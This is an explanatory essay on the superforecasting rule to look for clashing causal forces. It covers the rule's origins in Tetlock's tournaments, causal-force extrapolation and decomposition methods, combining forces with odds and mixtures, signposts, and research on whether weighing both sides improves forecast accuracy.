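# Looking for clashing causal forces: a superforecasting rule and its use on AI timelines

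## What the fifth commandment says and where it came from

"Look for the clashing causal forces at work in each problem" is the fifth of the "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", a list of short rules for estimating the probabilities of future events accurately. The list is the appendix to *Superforecasting* (2015), a popular book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has measured the accuracy of political forecasts since the 1980s, and Gardner is a journalist. Their advice, roughly, is to find what pushes an outcome each way, then make one forecast that takes account of all of it.

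### The tournaments behind the list

The book grew out of a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from September 2011 to June 2015. Five research teams had to submit probabilities every morning on the same questions about world affairs. The contest asked nearly 500 questions in total, and most forecasts were for more than a month but less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which drew more than 20,000 volunteers. By Tetlock and Gardner's account, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

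Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its participants "superforecasters." Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, warns against reading too much into the name, because any group of forecasters has a top 2% and nothing shows a natural gap between these and the rest. Their skill does seem to last. About 70% of one year's superforecasters kept the rank the next year, more than luck alone would produce.

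As far as AI Impacts could tell in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the percentages above compare Brier scores. For a yes/no question, the Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The tournament used the original version of the score, which adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no". That doubles every figure, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. Doug Lorch, the best individual in the second year, scored 0.14.

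If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest, and so best, when p equals q. This matters for the fifth commandment because inflating a probability, whether to sound bold or to favor a pet cause, worsens the score on average. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar series for scientists and technologists, Tetlock (2015) said the purpose of Brier scoring is to reward people for reporting what they really think.

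### The text

The commandment is two paragraphs long. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces it along with the rest of the appendix.

Tetlock and Gardner begin by saying that for every good policy argument, there is "typically a counterargument that is at least ..." They do not claim that the two are equally strong. In their foreign policy example, a devout dove who believes that threats of military action never bring peace should be open to being wrong about Iran, as should a devout hawk who believes that appeasement never works.

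They then ask each side to list, in advance, the events that would nudge it toward the other. These events, called signposts, should be ones an outsider could check. A dove in 2015 might have written down that an Iranian offer to cut uranium enrichment would count in the hawks' favor if it came days after a naval build-up and after a year of fruitless talks.

The timing matters because people are good at excusing a failed forecast after the fact. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two classic excuses: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberal political advisers in the 1980s were sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservative ones were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Gorbachev upset both camps' predictions, both explained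 their errors away. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, had already proposed a remedy close to the one in the commandment. Advocates on either side of a policy debate would specify beforehand what they expected, what evidence would settle the matter, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong."

The commandment's second paragraph is about combining different views, which the book calls "the really hard part". In classical dialectics, a thesis meets an antithesis and the two produce a synthesis. Tetlock and Gardner want forecasters to combine more than two views, as a dragonfly's eye forms a single image from many. Moontower Meta's *notes on superforecasting* include an example Tetlock uses for this "dragonfly eye". In a guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average pick. A perfectly logical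 player who expects perfectly logical rivals picks 0. A player who expects the others not to think at all assumes an average of 50 and picks 33. Halfway between these picks is 16.5, and in the actual contest the winning number was 13. Neither view was right about the crowd on its own, because the crowd contained both sorts of player.

Tetlock and Gardner write that a forecaster who does this well turns from a stock dove or hawk into a "dove-hawk", with a view of *when* tougher or softer policies are likelier to work. A dove-hawk might say that threats tend to work on a government that can back down in private and fail on one that would fall if it backed down, and then ask which kind Iran has. Someone splitting the difference would say that threats work about half the time. The synthesis Tetlock and Gardner have in mind is conditional, so in a particular case it can be far from that midpoint.

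Good Judgment, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, publishes its own version of the commandments, which keeps the hawk, the dove and the list of signs but leaves out the paragraph on synthesis. A reader who knows only that version could reasonably conclude that the rule is about being fair to opponents. The company also describes the behaviors on the list as "experimentally demonstrated" to raise accuracy, which goes further than the evidence. The project tested a one-hour tutorial as a whole, and Tetlock said in a later session of *Edge Master Class 2015* that he had only hunches about which parts of the training improved accuracy.

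### Causes and arguments are not the same

The commandment's heading refers to causal forces, but nearly all the text under it is about arguments, sides and views. Often this makes little difference, since a hawk's argument is usually a claim that some cause, such as fear of attack, moves governments. Arguments and causes don't always match, though, as in one of the tournament's own questions.

The question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find evidence of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, many years after his death. Tetlock told the Edge class that some forecasters with strong political views read this as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no because they believed Israel hadn't. Even weighing the best cases for Israeli guilt and innocence fairly would have addressed the wrong question, because an Israeli assassination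 was only one of several ways polonium could have got into the body. The best superforecasters considered each way separately and ended up on the higher side of "maybe". The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

Powerful causes can also be at work when hardly anyone is arguing about them. Gardner and Tetlock point out that a complex system is often stable because many forces inside it push against each other and happen to balance, much as the ground looks still before an earthquake. Tunisia and Egypt looked stable for decades, though analysts knew, and often said, that forces capable of producing unrest were present. They could not know that the police would humiliate a fruit seller in December 2010, that he would set himself on fire, and that governments would fall. A forecaster who had listed every opposing force in Tunisia in 2009 would have understood the country better but still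 could not have predicted when the unrest would come.

The commandment is therefore more useful if we start from its heading. Opposing forces are causes that push the same outcome in different directions, such as making it more or less likely, or making it happen sooner or later. Arguments are a quick way to find these forces, because partisans have already done much of the searching. But we need to translate each argument into a claim about what would make the event happen or stop it, and some arguments will turn out to be about blame or a related question.

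### How it differs from the third commandment

The fifth commandment is easy to confuse with the third, which is to balance the outside and inside views. To take the outside view, a forecaster finds a set of similar past cases (a comparison class) and uses the frequency of the event in that set (the base rate) as a starting probability. The inside view is what the forecaster knows about the particular case.

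Slate Star Codex gives the example of a war between North and South Korea. The two countries last fought about 50 years ago, so the chance of war per decade should be no more than about 20%. North Korea now has fewer allies and so less reason to start a war, which lowers the estimate to perhaps 15%.

The starting 20% does not depend on any causes. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, likewise did not need to know why people run late to correct his employees' estimates of how long a task would take. He habitually doubled them and moved to the next unit of time, so that an hour became two days. The fifth commandment applies mainly to the second step, where the 20% becomes 15%. The Korean adjustment relies on a single force that lowers the estimate. A forecaster following the commandment would look for a force that raises it, and might find one in the same fact, since a government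 with few allies also has fewer patrons to hold it back. The forecaster would then have to judge whether the estimate should be 15%, 20% or more, a choice that someone who stopped at the first force would never consider.

Even the book does not separate the two rules sharply. According to Clark's reading notes on the same chapters, Tetlock and Gardner also use "thesis, antithesis, synthesis" to describe merging the outside view with the inside view. The base rate then becomes one more of the perspectives that the book's "dragonfly eye" combines.

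### Foxes, hedgehogs and self-subversion

Most of the commandment was already in Tetlock's work ten years earlier. From 1984 to 2004 he collected about 29,000 political and economic predictions from 284 experts, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a mechanical rule that predicted more of the same. The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their ideology, credentials or access to classified information.

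Tetlock took his names for the two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who found them in a fragment of Greek poetry that says the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favorite idea across many fields and were quick to call events certain or impossible. Gardner and Tetlock write that they were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources, changed direction partway through an explanation and were happy to say "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes beat chance and sometimes the mechanical rule too, though not by much. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that foxes did better on both of the study's measures, calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen got higher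 probabilities than events that did not). Foxes were also more willing to see the case for opposing outcomes.

That last trait is the closest to the fifth commandment, and Tetlock measured something like it in his 2005 book. In a passage reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, he reports that experts who framed arguments as "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident and received less public attention. The correlation with lower overconfidence was a moderate 0.37, and overconfidence is only one part of accuracy. Psychologists have since scored the same habit in written forecasts under the name integrative complexity. The 2005 book also contains an early version of the rule. *Finding the Foxes* (Holthaus, 2022) quotes its description of accurate forecasters as moderates who "factor conflicting considerations" into their judgments by flexible weighted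 averaging.

To form a dragonfly-eye view, foxes rely on hedgehogs who have each followed one cause as far as it goes. Tetlock told the Edge class that foxes are somewhat parasitic because they take the best pieces from hedgehogs of the left and the right, and from "doomsters" and "boomsters". Asked whether foxes would do as well without hedgehogs to borrow from, he answered, "Probably not."

The commandment's other source is the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of "self-subversion", which means arguing in earnest against one's own position. Tetlock had devoted a chapter of the 2005 book to it, and in the Edge class he illustrated it with the end of the Cold War. A self-subverting liberal who disliked Reagan would admit that the Soviet Union might still exist if not for him, while a self-subverting conservative who admired him would admit that it might well have collapsed anyway, because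 so many other forces were at work. Tetlock thought that people who do this find it hard to keep extreme views.

Self-subversion is stricter than acknowledging a counterargument. A liberal can grant that conservatives have a point about Reagan without changing any forecasts. But a liberal who grants that the Soviet Union might have survived without him accepts a specific causal claim, and then has to apply it when making forecasts about the next hard-line president.

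### The complaint about balance

When the appendix was posted on LessWrong as *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, a commenter called it "exceedingly useless". The commenter wrote that most of the suggestions tell the reader to find the right balance between two extremes but give too little context to find it. The commenter suspected that Tetlock had talked to skilled people and noticed that they had a feel for such things, but never extracted the models behind it. The wording of the list partly supports the criticism. Three of the headings begin "Strike the right balance", and in the tenth commandment Tetlock and Gardner say that carrying out *each* commandment means balancing opposing errors. The poster replied that the modeling was in the book, with one chapter for each commandment. That is hard to reconcile with the table of contents, although AI Impacts did find a more helpful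 recipe in the fifth chapter than in the appendix.

Tetlock and Gardner write in the fifth commandment itself that synthesis has no "paint-by-number rules" and is an art of reconciling subjective judgments. They add an eleventh commandment, "Don't treat commandments as commandments", which quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke on the impossibility of binding rules. Instead of a rule, they recommend practice. Just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a physics textbook, forecasters learn to balance opposing forces by making forecasts, scoring them and correcting their errors.

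This is a decent answer for the tournament questions, because most of those forecasts ran for less than a year, and a volunteer who gave too much weight to one side would see it in their Brier score soon enough to adjust. It is a weaker answer for slow questions. The accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell close to chance at three to five years out, and a forecaster working at that range gets very few chances to practice and learn from the results. For these questions, the list of signs, which takes up one sentence of the commandment, may be more useful than the advice on synthesis, since some of the signs can appear years before the outcome.

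## How to find opposing forces and combine them into one forecast

Tetlock and Gardner give no method for the synthesis they ask for, but a forecaster can still do most of the steps in a fixed order. An invented example is the question of whether a city's transit workers will go on strike this year, when their contract expires.

1. Start from a base rate. The workers went on strike in 4 of the last 20 years in which a contract expired, so the starting probability is 20%.
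2. List the forces by direction. Prices have risen faster than wages, which makes a strike likelier. The union has nearly emptied its strike fund, which makes one less likely.
3. Judge how strong each force is and whether it is growing. If inflation is already slowing, the pay grievance may have faded by the time of the vote.
4. Check which forces share a cause. Anger about rents may be the pay grievance under another name.
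5. Combine the forces with the base rate to get one probability.
6. Write down the signposts, with dates.

The base rate comes from the book's third commandment, and the list of forces, the combining and the signposts come from the fifth. The fifth does not mention judging whether a force is growing or checking for shared causes, so those two steps are additions, as is the arithmetic below. Much of this material is older than the book and comes from researchers who wanted to improve statistical forecasts by adding what people know about causes.

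### When the causes run against the trend

A statistical program can extend the trend in a series of numbers, such as yearly sales, but it doesn't account for the trend's causes. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) proposed adding a human judgment of the net direction in which causes are pushing the series, using five categories. In their tests they made these judgments themselves from general knowledge, without consulting subject experts.

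| Type of force | Push when the series has been rising | Push when it has been falling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Sales of a well-marketed product |
| Decay | Down | Down | Cost of making a technical product |
| Supporting | Up | Down | House prices, perhaps |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventories |
| Regressing | Toward an average | Toward an average | A player's batting average |

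Here, "opposing" describes a single force that pushes against the existing trend in a series, a narrower meaning than in the fifth commandment. For example, managers cut inventories when storage gets expensive and rebuild them when customers start to face shortages.

Most methods of extending a trend carry the recent movement forward whichever way it points, which assumes supporting forces. Armstrong and Collopy found no supporting forces in the 79 series they could classify with confidence. They proposed a rule: "Do not extrapolate trends if they are contrary to causal forces." Under this rule, if sales of a product have dipped while its market is growing and its maker is advertising heavily, the forecast should be no change, rather than a further fall or a recovery.

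They tested the categories on yearly economic and demographic series from the M-Competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods. Each author classified 126 series independently, and they set aside 22 whose forces they could not identify. They forecast the other 104 with a program that blends four ways of extending a trend, once with the forces entered and once without. Entering the forces cut the median percentage error by about 4% for forecasts one year ahead and 12% for forecasts six years ahead. The six-year gain came from the 79 series with clear forces. For the other 25, where the authors disagreed or were unsure, entering the forces made the forecasts slightly worse, but not by a statistically significant amount.

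This is weaker evidence about clashing forces than it may seem. Armstrong and Collopy classified the causal forces as growth in 92% of the 79 clear series, and 96% had been rising. The causes and the trend agreed in nearly all of them, so the program mostly determined when to trust a trend.

The 20 series in which the causes and the recent trend disagreed are a better test. For these, Armstrong and Collopy compared Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that projects the recent trend, with a "random walk" forecast, which repeats the last value. One year ahead, the random walk had a median error of 6.8%, against 8.3% for Holt's method. Six years ahead, its error was 11.9%, which was 40% lower than the 19.9% for Holt's method.

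They then tried the rule on four more data sets and reported that it cut errors by 17% across 943 short-range forecasts and by 43% across 723 long-range ones. US Navy personnel numbers supplied 688 of the 943 forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy treated these numbers as a kind of inventory, so they expected opposing forces to be common. They had no information about other forces, such as growth, and counted every trend as contrary. For epidemics in China, they classified trends by whether the curve was bending downward. That leaves 134 short-range forecasts, on product sales and a mixed set of economic and population figures, for which they judged the causes series by series. The rule still reduced errors there, and on the longer forecasts it cut the median error from 28.1% to 18.0% for product sales and from 35.6% to 16.2% for the mixed set. But only about a fifth of the economic trends were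 contrary, so they put the average gain across all long-range economic forecasts at almost 9%.

A 1980 bet between the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon illustrates the rule. Ehrlich bet that the real prices of five metals would be higher in ten years. Prices had been rising, and he expected them to keep rising as supplies ran down. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001) classifies the net force on metal prices as "decay", or downward, because better prospecting, cheaper extraction and new substitutes outweigh exhaustion. Simon won on all five metals. However, Armstrong and colleagues made their forecasts after the bet was settled, so it is a weak test of the rule.

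Causal forces also affect how far a forecast's range should extend on each side. In *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (2001) examined 671 forecasts for series whose trends ran against the causal forces. They found that 81% of the errors fell in the direction of those forces, rising to 89% for forecasts six years ahead. They suggest shifting the whole range in that direction.

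Ignoring a trend entirely is a crude fix, and other researchers doubt that rules of this sort work well across different settings. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) responds to a later checklist in which Armstrong and two colleagues mainly advised forecasters to be conservative. Fildes and Petropoulos tested common methods on 998 monthly series. The best overall was one that keeps the trend but shrinks it as the forecast reaches further ahead. On stable series, a more flexible method that some would call unconservative beat simpler ones by about 35%. Fildes and Petropoulos accept much of the checklist, but they say nobody should apply it automatically and that the evidence for many of its guidelines is slight. For someone who suspects, but does not know, that the causes now work against a trend, shrinking the trend seems the safer choice.

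### Splitting the problem so the forces separate

A more basic limit of the five categories is that the person classifying a series has to give it one net force, which means weighing the clashing causes before the method starts. In the cases the fifth commandment is about, where the causes pull different ways and the net effect is unclear, Armstrong and colleagues advise entering "unknown".

Armstrong and Collopy saw this problem in 1993 and thought the most promising answer was to split the series into parts, each with forces in one direction. The method is now called decomposition by causal forces. Their standard example is road deaths in the UK. More driving pushes deaths up, while safer cars and roads push them down. So the forecaster writes

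deaths = miles driven × deaths per mile,

forecasts each part from its own trend, and multiplies the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that miles driven grow 3% a year and deaths per mile fall 4% a year. Over ten years, miles driven are multiplied by 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34, and deaths per mile by 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.665. The product is about 0.89, so total deaths fall by about 11%. Someone who considered only the growth in driving would predict a 34% rise in deaths, and someone who considered only the improvement in safety would predict a 34% fall.

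Even the direction of the answer depends on the rates. If deaths per mile fall by only 2% a year, total deaths rise by about 10%. The break-even point is a fall of roughly 2.9% a year. People can agree that driving is increasing and that cars are getting safer and still not know whether total deaths will go up. They need to argue about whether deaths per mile will fall faster or slower than 2.9% a year.

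Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested the method on 12 yearly series in *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (2005). The series covered car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production, and ran for 16 to 56 years. They made 800 forecasts, one to ten years ahead, moving the starting point forward through each series. They expected the method to work when the forecaster knows enough to split the series into parts whose forces are consistent, and can forecast each part fairly accurately. Splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half in the nine series that met these conditions fully or partly, but had little effect in the other three.

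The second condition is stricter in the journal abstract of *Decomposition by causal forces* (2005), where the forecasts for each part should be *more* accurate than the forecast for the whole series. A forecaster can check this by hiding the last few years of data and seeing how well each method predicts them.

Multiplying forecasts also multiplies their errors, so it's worth checking whether splitting a forecast is likely to help. If both parts come out 20% too high, the total comes out 44% too high. In an earlier test on British road deaths, injuries and accidents, Armstrong and colleagues found that splitting cut the error by 16% in the 150 forecasts that passed a check of this kind, but raised it by 42% in the 75 that failed. The parts can also affect each other. Heavy traffic slows cars, and slower crashes kill fewer people, so a surge in driving might lower the number of deaths per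 mile.

### Combining forces on a yes/no question

The strike question has no series to split, but there is a similar calculation for probabilities. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% base rate is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose the pay grievance triples the odds of a strike and the empty strike fund halves them:

0.25 × 3 × ½ = 0.375.

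To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Here 0.375/1.375 gives 27%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. For the pay grievance, a ratio of 3 means wages had fallen behind prices three times as often in strike years as in quiet ones. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the same formula in logarithms, so the forecaster adds instead of multiplying. In that form, a force that triples the odds and one that cuts them to a third cancel.

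Thinking about where the ratio comes from also prevents double counting. If wages had lagged behind prices in nearly all of the 20 past contract years, the grievance would be about equally common in strike years and quiet years, so its ratio would be close to 1. The base rate would already include its effect.

The multiplication is valid only if the forces are independent among the years that ended in strikes and also among the quiet years. Within each group, knowing that wages lagged should not help us guess the state of the strike fund. Anger about rents is not independent of lagging pay if the same inflation raised rents and eroded wages. A forecaster who triples the odds once for pay and again for rents has then counted one force twice. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × ½ = 1.125, and the forecast rises from 27% to 53% without any new information.

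The remedy is to judge how much each force should change the forecast, given the forces already counted. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, illustrates this with three students who start at even odds and each find a different piece of evidence worth 3 to 1. One finds a statement by an official of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and another finds a report by the bank JP Morgan. Each student alone should forecast 75%. If the three pieces are independent, pooling them gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. But if the JP Morgan report just repeats what the official said, a forecaster who has already counted the statement should multiply the odds by 1 for the report.

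Writing out the arithmetic doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, a 2025 test of different instructions for AI models, is mildly discouraging on this point.

In that study, telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts significantly less accurate, and telling them to start with a base rate made no significant difference. The ratios are probably the weak point. Forecasters have to guess how much an empty strike fund lowers the odds of a strike, and putting that guess into a formula doesn't make it more reliable. Rerunning the calculation with different guesses shows how much each one matters. If the pay grievance only doubles the odds, the forecast is 20% instead of 27%, so it is not very sensitive to that guess.

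### Why 50% is usually the wrong compromise

Good reasons on both sides seldom justify a forecast of 50%, even though it can feel like the honest answer. If the pay grievance and the empty strike fund cancelled each other out exactly, the forecast would go back to the base rate of 20%.

Retreating to 50% can also worsen a forecaster's score. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Someone who says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Even if their calibration is imperfect, they still beat 50% as long as the events happen more than 65% of the time. Below that, 50% would have scored better. A forecast of 50% is right when the forecaster has no idea, or when the base rate and the forces lead there.

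### When the two stories can't both be true

Averaging causes a different problem in questions about *when* or *how much*. Suppose opponents have sued over a city's planned tram line. The line should open in about 2 years if the court dismisses the case, or in about 10 if the opponents win and planning starts again. A forecaster who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely might average them and say 6 years, but almost nothing that could happen in court would lead to the line opening then.

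A better forecast is a mixture, which keeps both stories and gives each a probability. Suppose each story's opening date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. One common way to combine the curves is quantile averaging, which averages the dates by matching the early end of one curve with the early end of the other, the middle with the middle, and so on. This gives a single bell curve centered on year 6, with a 95% chance that the line opens between years 4 and 8. The other common way is to average the probabilities, as a mixture does, which gives a curve with two peaks and only about a 2% chance of an opening in those years.

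*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, points out that both methods give the same mean. But averaging the dates tends to produce a more confident forecast, and in the tram case that confidence is false because most of the uncertainty is the disagreement between the stories. Averaging the dates can make sense in other cases. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that this method preserves the shape of the curves when they all belong to the same family, which is reasonable if two forecasters are estimating the same thing and have only made different errors. *Forecast combinations* also cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which this method did better than averaging probabilities when the individual forecasts had large biases.

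So the forecaster has to decide whether the forces act together or belong to rival accounts of what will happen. The pay grievance and the empty strike fund act on the same union at the same time, so the forecaster should multiply their ratios. The court will either dismiss the tram case or not, so the forecaster should average the forecasts for the two outcomes, weighting each by how likely that outcome is. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, recommends averaging when one of several models is right and the forecaster can't tell which. It also describes a case where averaging fails, in which two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each come down to 25%. The average is 25%, but each expert's evidence divided the odds by three, so together the evidence should divide them by nine, from 1:1 to 1:9, which is 10%.

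The dove-hawk's conditional view of threats is a mixture of this kind.

### Writing signposts

Signposts help to settle which story applies. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of this technique from intelligence analysis, describes listing the events expected under each hypothesis and reviewing the lists regularly. People who disagree can then watch the same list instead of arguing about each other's judgment. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to structured methods of analysis, presents such techniques as a way around the limits of an analyst's own mind-set.

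A usable signpost specifies an event, a date and a source that both sides accept. "The court orders a full trial by June 30" is much better than "The lawsuit gets serious", because the two sides will disagree about whether the lawsuit has become serious. The forecaster should also write down how likely the event is under each story, since that determines how far the forecast should move.

Suppose a trial order by June has a 60% chance if the tram's opponents are going to win and a 20% chance if they are going to lose. If the order comes, the odds of the 10-year story triple, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If June passes without an order, the odds halve and the probability falls to 33%, because the chance of no order is 40% if the opponents are going to win and 80% if they are going to lose. Writing both numbers down in advance makes it harder to treat an order as important but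 ignore its absence.

For a slow trend, the break-even point is a natural signpost. In the road example, someone who expects deaths to fall could agree to reconsider if official figures show deaths per mile falling by less than 2.9% a year, on average, over the next three years. They could then find out after three years, instead of ten, that safety was improving too slowly to reduce deaths.

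## Whether weighing both sides makes forecasts more accurate

Accurate forecasters tend to weigh conflicting views when they explain their forecasts. It is less clear whether this makes them more accurate, because no experiment in the forecasting tournaments tested the fifth commandment on its own. The training trials taught several skills at once, and laboratory experiments on second-guessing oneself mostly used simpler tasks than political forecasting.

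### What accurate forecasters write

The most direct evidence comes from rationales, the short explanations that tournament forecasters write alongside their probabilities. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) scored nearly 97,000 of them for integrative complexity, a 1 to 7 rating of how far a text recognizes several perspectives and connects them. The figures below are from the study's manuscript, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

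A text scores 1 if it treats the matter as simply right or wrong, 3 if it develops at least two perspectives, and 5 if it also connects them explicitly. To score 7, it must explain explicitly how the perspectives interact or trade off.

In 2019, for example, forecasters had to say whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster, whose explanation scored 1.5, wrote that the country had fired a short-range missile and some rockets in May, had no fear of testing, and would likely test again, if only to annoy its opponents. Another, whose explanation scored 4, wrote that North Korea might feel forgotten while President Trump dealt with Iran, trade disputes and his re-election, and that its missile tests in 2017 had brought him to the negotiating table. But this forecaster added that too much attention could get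 North Korea into trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

The second forecaster roughly followed the fifth commandment by finding a force on each side and allowing for both in the forecast. The first gave reasons for only one side, and the main evidence was about missiles with too short a range to count.

Psychologists divide integrative complexity into two parts. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing conflicting perspectives, and elaborative complexity comes from giving many reasons for one side. Karvetski and colleagues expected only the dialectical part to predict accuracy. Earlier research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and elaborative complexity to higher confidence, and political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident.

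Their first study covered 485 people whom IARPA hired for a 2019 tournament through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It compared each forecast with the consensus on the same question on the same day. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.18 with the use of comparison classes, 0.12 with the number of words and 0.11 with elaborative complexity. These correlations are weak, and even differences in dialectical complexity account for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

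Length is a complication because long rationales scored higher on everything, with correlations above 0.70. We can estimate how much of the result is due to length by assuming a correlation of exactly 0.70 and using the standard formula for a partial correlation:

(0.20 − 0.12 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.16.

So most of the link between dialectical complexity and accuracy remains among people who write equally long rationales. The same calculation for elaborative complexity gives only 0.04, which means giving more reasons for one side barely predicts accuracy once we account for how much someone wrote.

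The second study used the Good Judgment Project's data, with 1,948 forecaster-years, each one person's record in one year. The correlations with accuracy were higher, at 0.28 for dialectical complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. Neither study gives much reason to prefer the fifth commandment to the third, which covers base rates.

The higher figures are also harder to interpret, because this study mixed ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, who had training and worked together in elite teams. In the fourth year, superforecasters wrote 83 words per rationale on average, while untrained people working alone wrote 28. Karvetski and colleagues estimated that each extra word adds about 0.006 to the dialectical score, so 55 more words would add about 0.33 points. For rationales of equal length, training, teamwork and superforecaster status together added another 0.21 points, which is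 a small difference in style on a seven-point scale.

Teamwork could also explain part of the link between dialectical complexity and accuracy. The project assigned ordinary forecasters to teams at random, so we can be fairly sure that teamwork raised both. But teammates also share news and point out each other's mistakes. A forecaster might mention a rival view because a teammate has just posted it, yet score better because of an article the same teammate found.

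A side experiment in the project's fourth year suggests that writing a more thorough rationale does little by itself to improve accuracy. Some forecasters were told they would be judged wholly or partly on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. This added about 21 words to each rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for teamwork.

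Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, found a similar pattern on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They compared the 500 most accurate of 2,284 users with the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote longer explanations and made more uncertain statements. The 15 short phrases that best identified a good forecaster included "However" at the start of a sentence, and the 15 that best identified a bad one included "will continue to".

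Hedging seems to be a less reliable sign of skill than weighing perspectives. In Karvetski and colleagues' second study, using words like "maybe" and "perhaps" was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.03). Training made forecasters more accurate and led them to use fewer of these words.

All of these measures work better when averaged over a person's rationales than when applied to a single one. Given one rationale from a superforecaster and one from a member of an ordinary trained team, a model that used all the text measures could pick out the superforecaster's only 64% of the time. A computer program produced the complexity scores. It can detect that a forecaster has set China's reaction against North Korea's wish for attention, but not whether China would object or whether the forecaster gave the objection the right weight.

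### What the training trials tested

The Good Judgment Project ran randomized trials of training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in each of the tournament's four years.

The first year had two courses. Probability training covered base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. Scenario training taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up, challenge their assumptions, identify the key causal drivers, and consider the best and worst cases. Compared with a control group, probability training improved scores by 10% and scenario training improved them by 11%. The difference between the two courses was not significant.

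Identifying causal drivers was the part of the first-year training closest to the fifth commandment, but it was only one part of a course, and any of the other parts could have produced the gain. The two courses may also have worked in much the same way. The project merged them in the second year, and the merged course improved scores by 12%. If each had taught something different, we might expect a gain closer to 20%. The comparison is rough, since the questions and many of the forecasters had changed, but the smaller gain would make sense if both courses mainly reduced overconfidence.

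A proper test of the commandment would give all forecasters the same questions and base rates, then ask a random half to list forces in both directions before answering. The project never tried to separate the effects of the individual principles because, as Chang and colleagues explain, it designed the training to win the tournament.

The closest test of this was a set of tick boxes that let trained forecasters mark which principles they had used in each explanation. By the fourth year, the training went by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, in which C stands for comparison classes and O for other perspectives. Ticking "comparison classes" was associated with better accuracy, and ticking "other perspectives" with worse.

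This result seems to count against the fifth commandment, but it is hard to interpret because the box covered something slightly different from "the other side". The guidelines, which Karvetski and colleagues reprint, describe "other perspectives" as a way to catch blind spots, such as revolutions and new technologies, that upset expectations. Someone who thinks hard about revolutions may assign them too high a probability.

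Forecasters also chose which boxes to tick. Explanations marked "post-mortem" were associated with worse accuracy too, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people doing post-mortems after bad forecasts. Similarly, forecasters may have looked for other perspectives when they had no good base rate and were unsure how to proceed.

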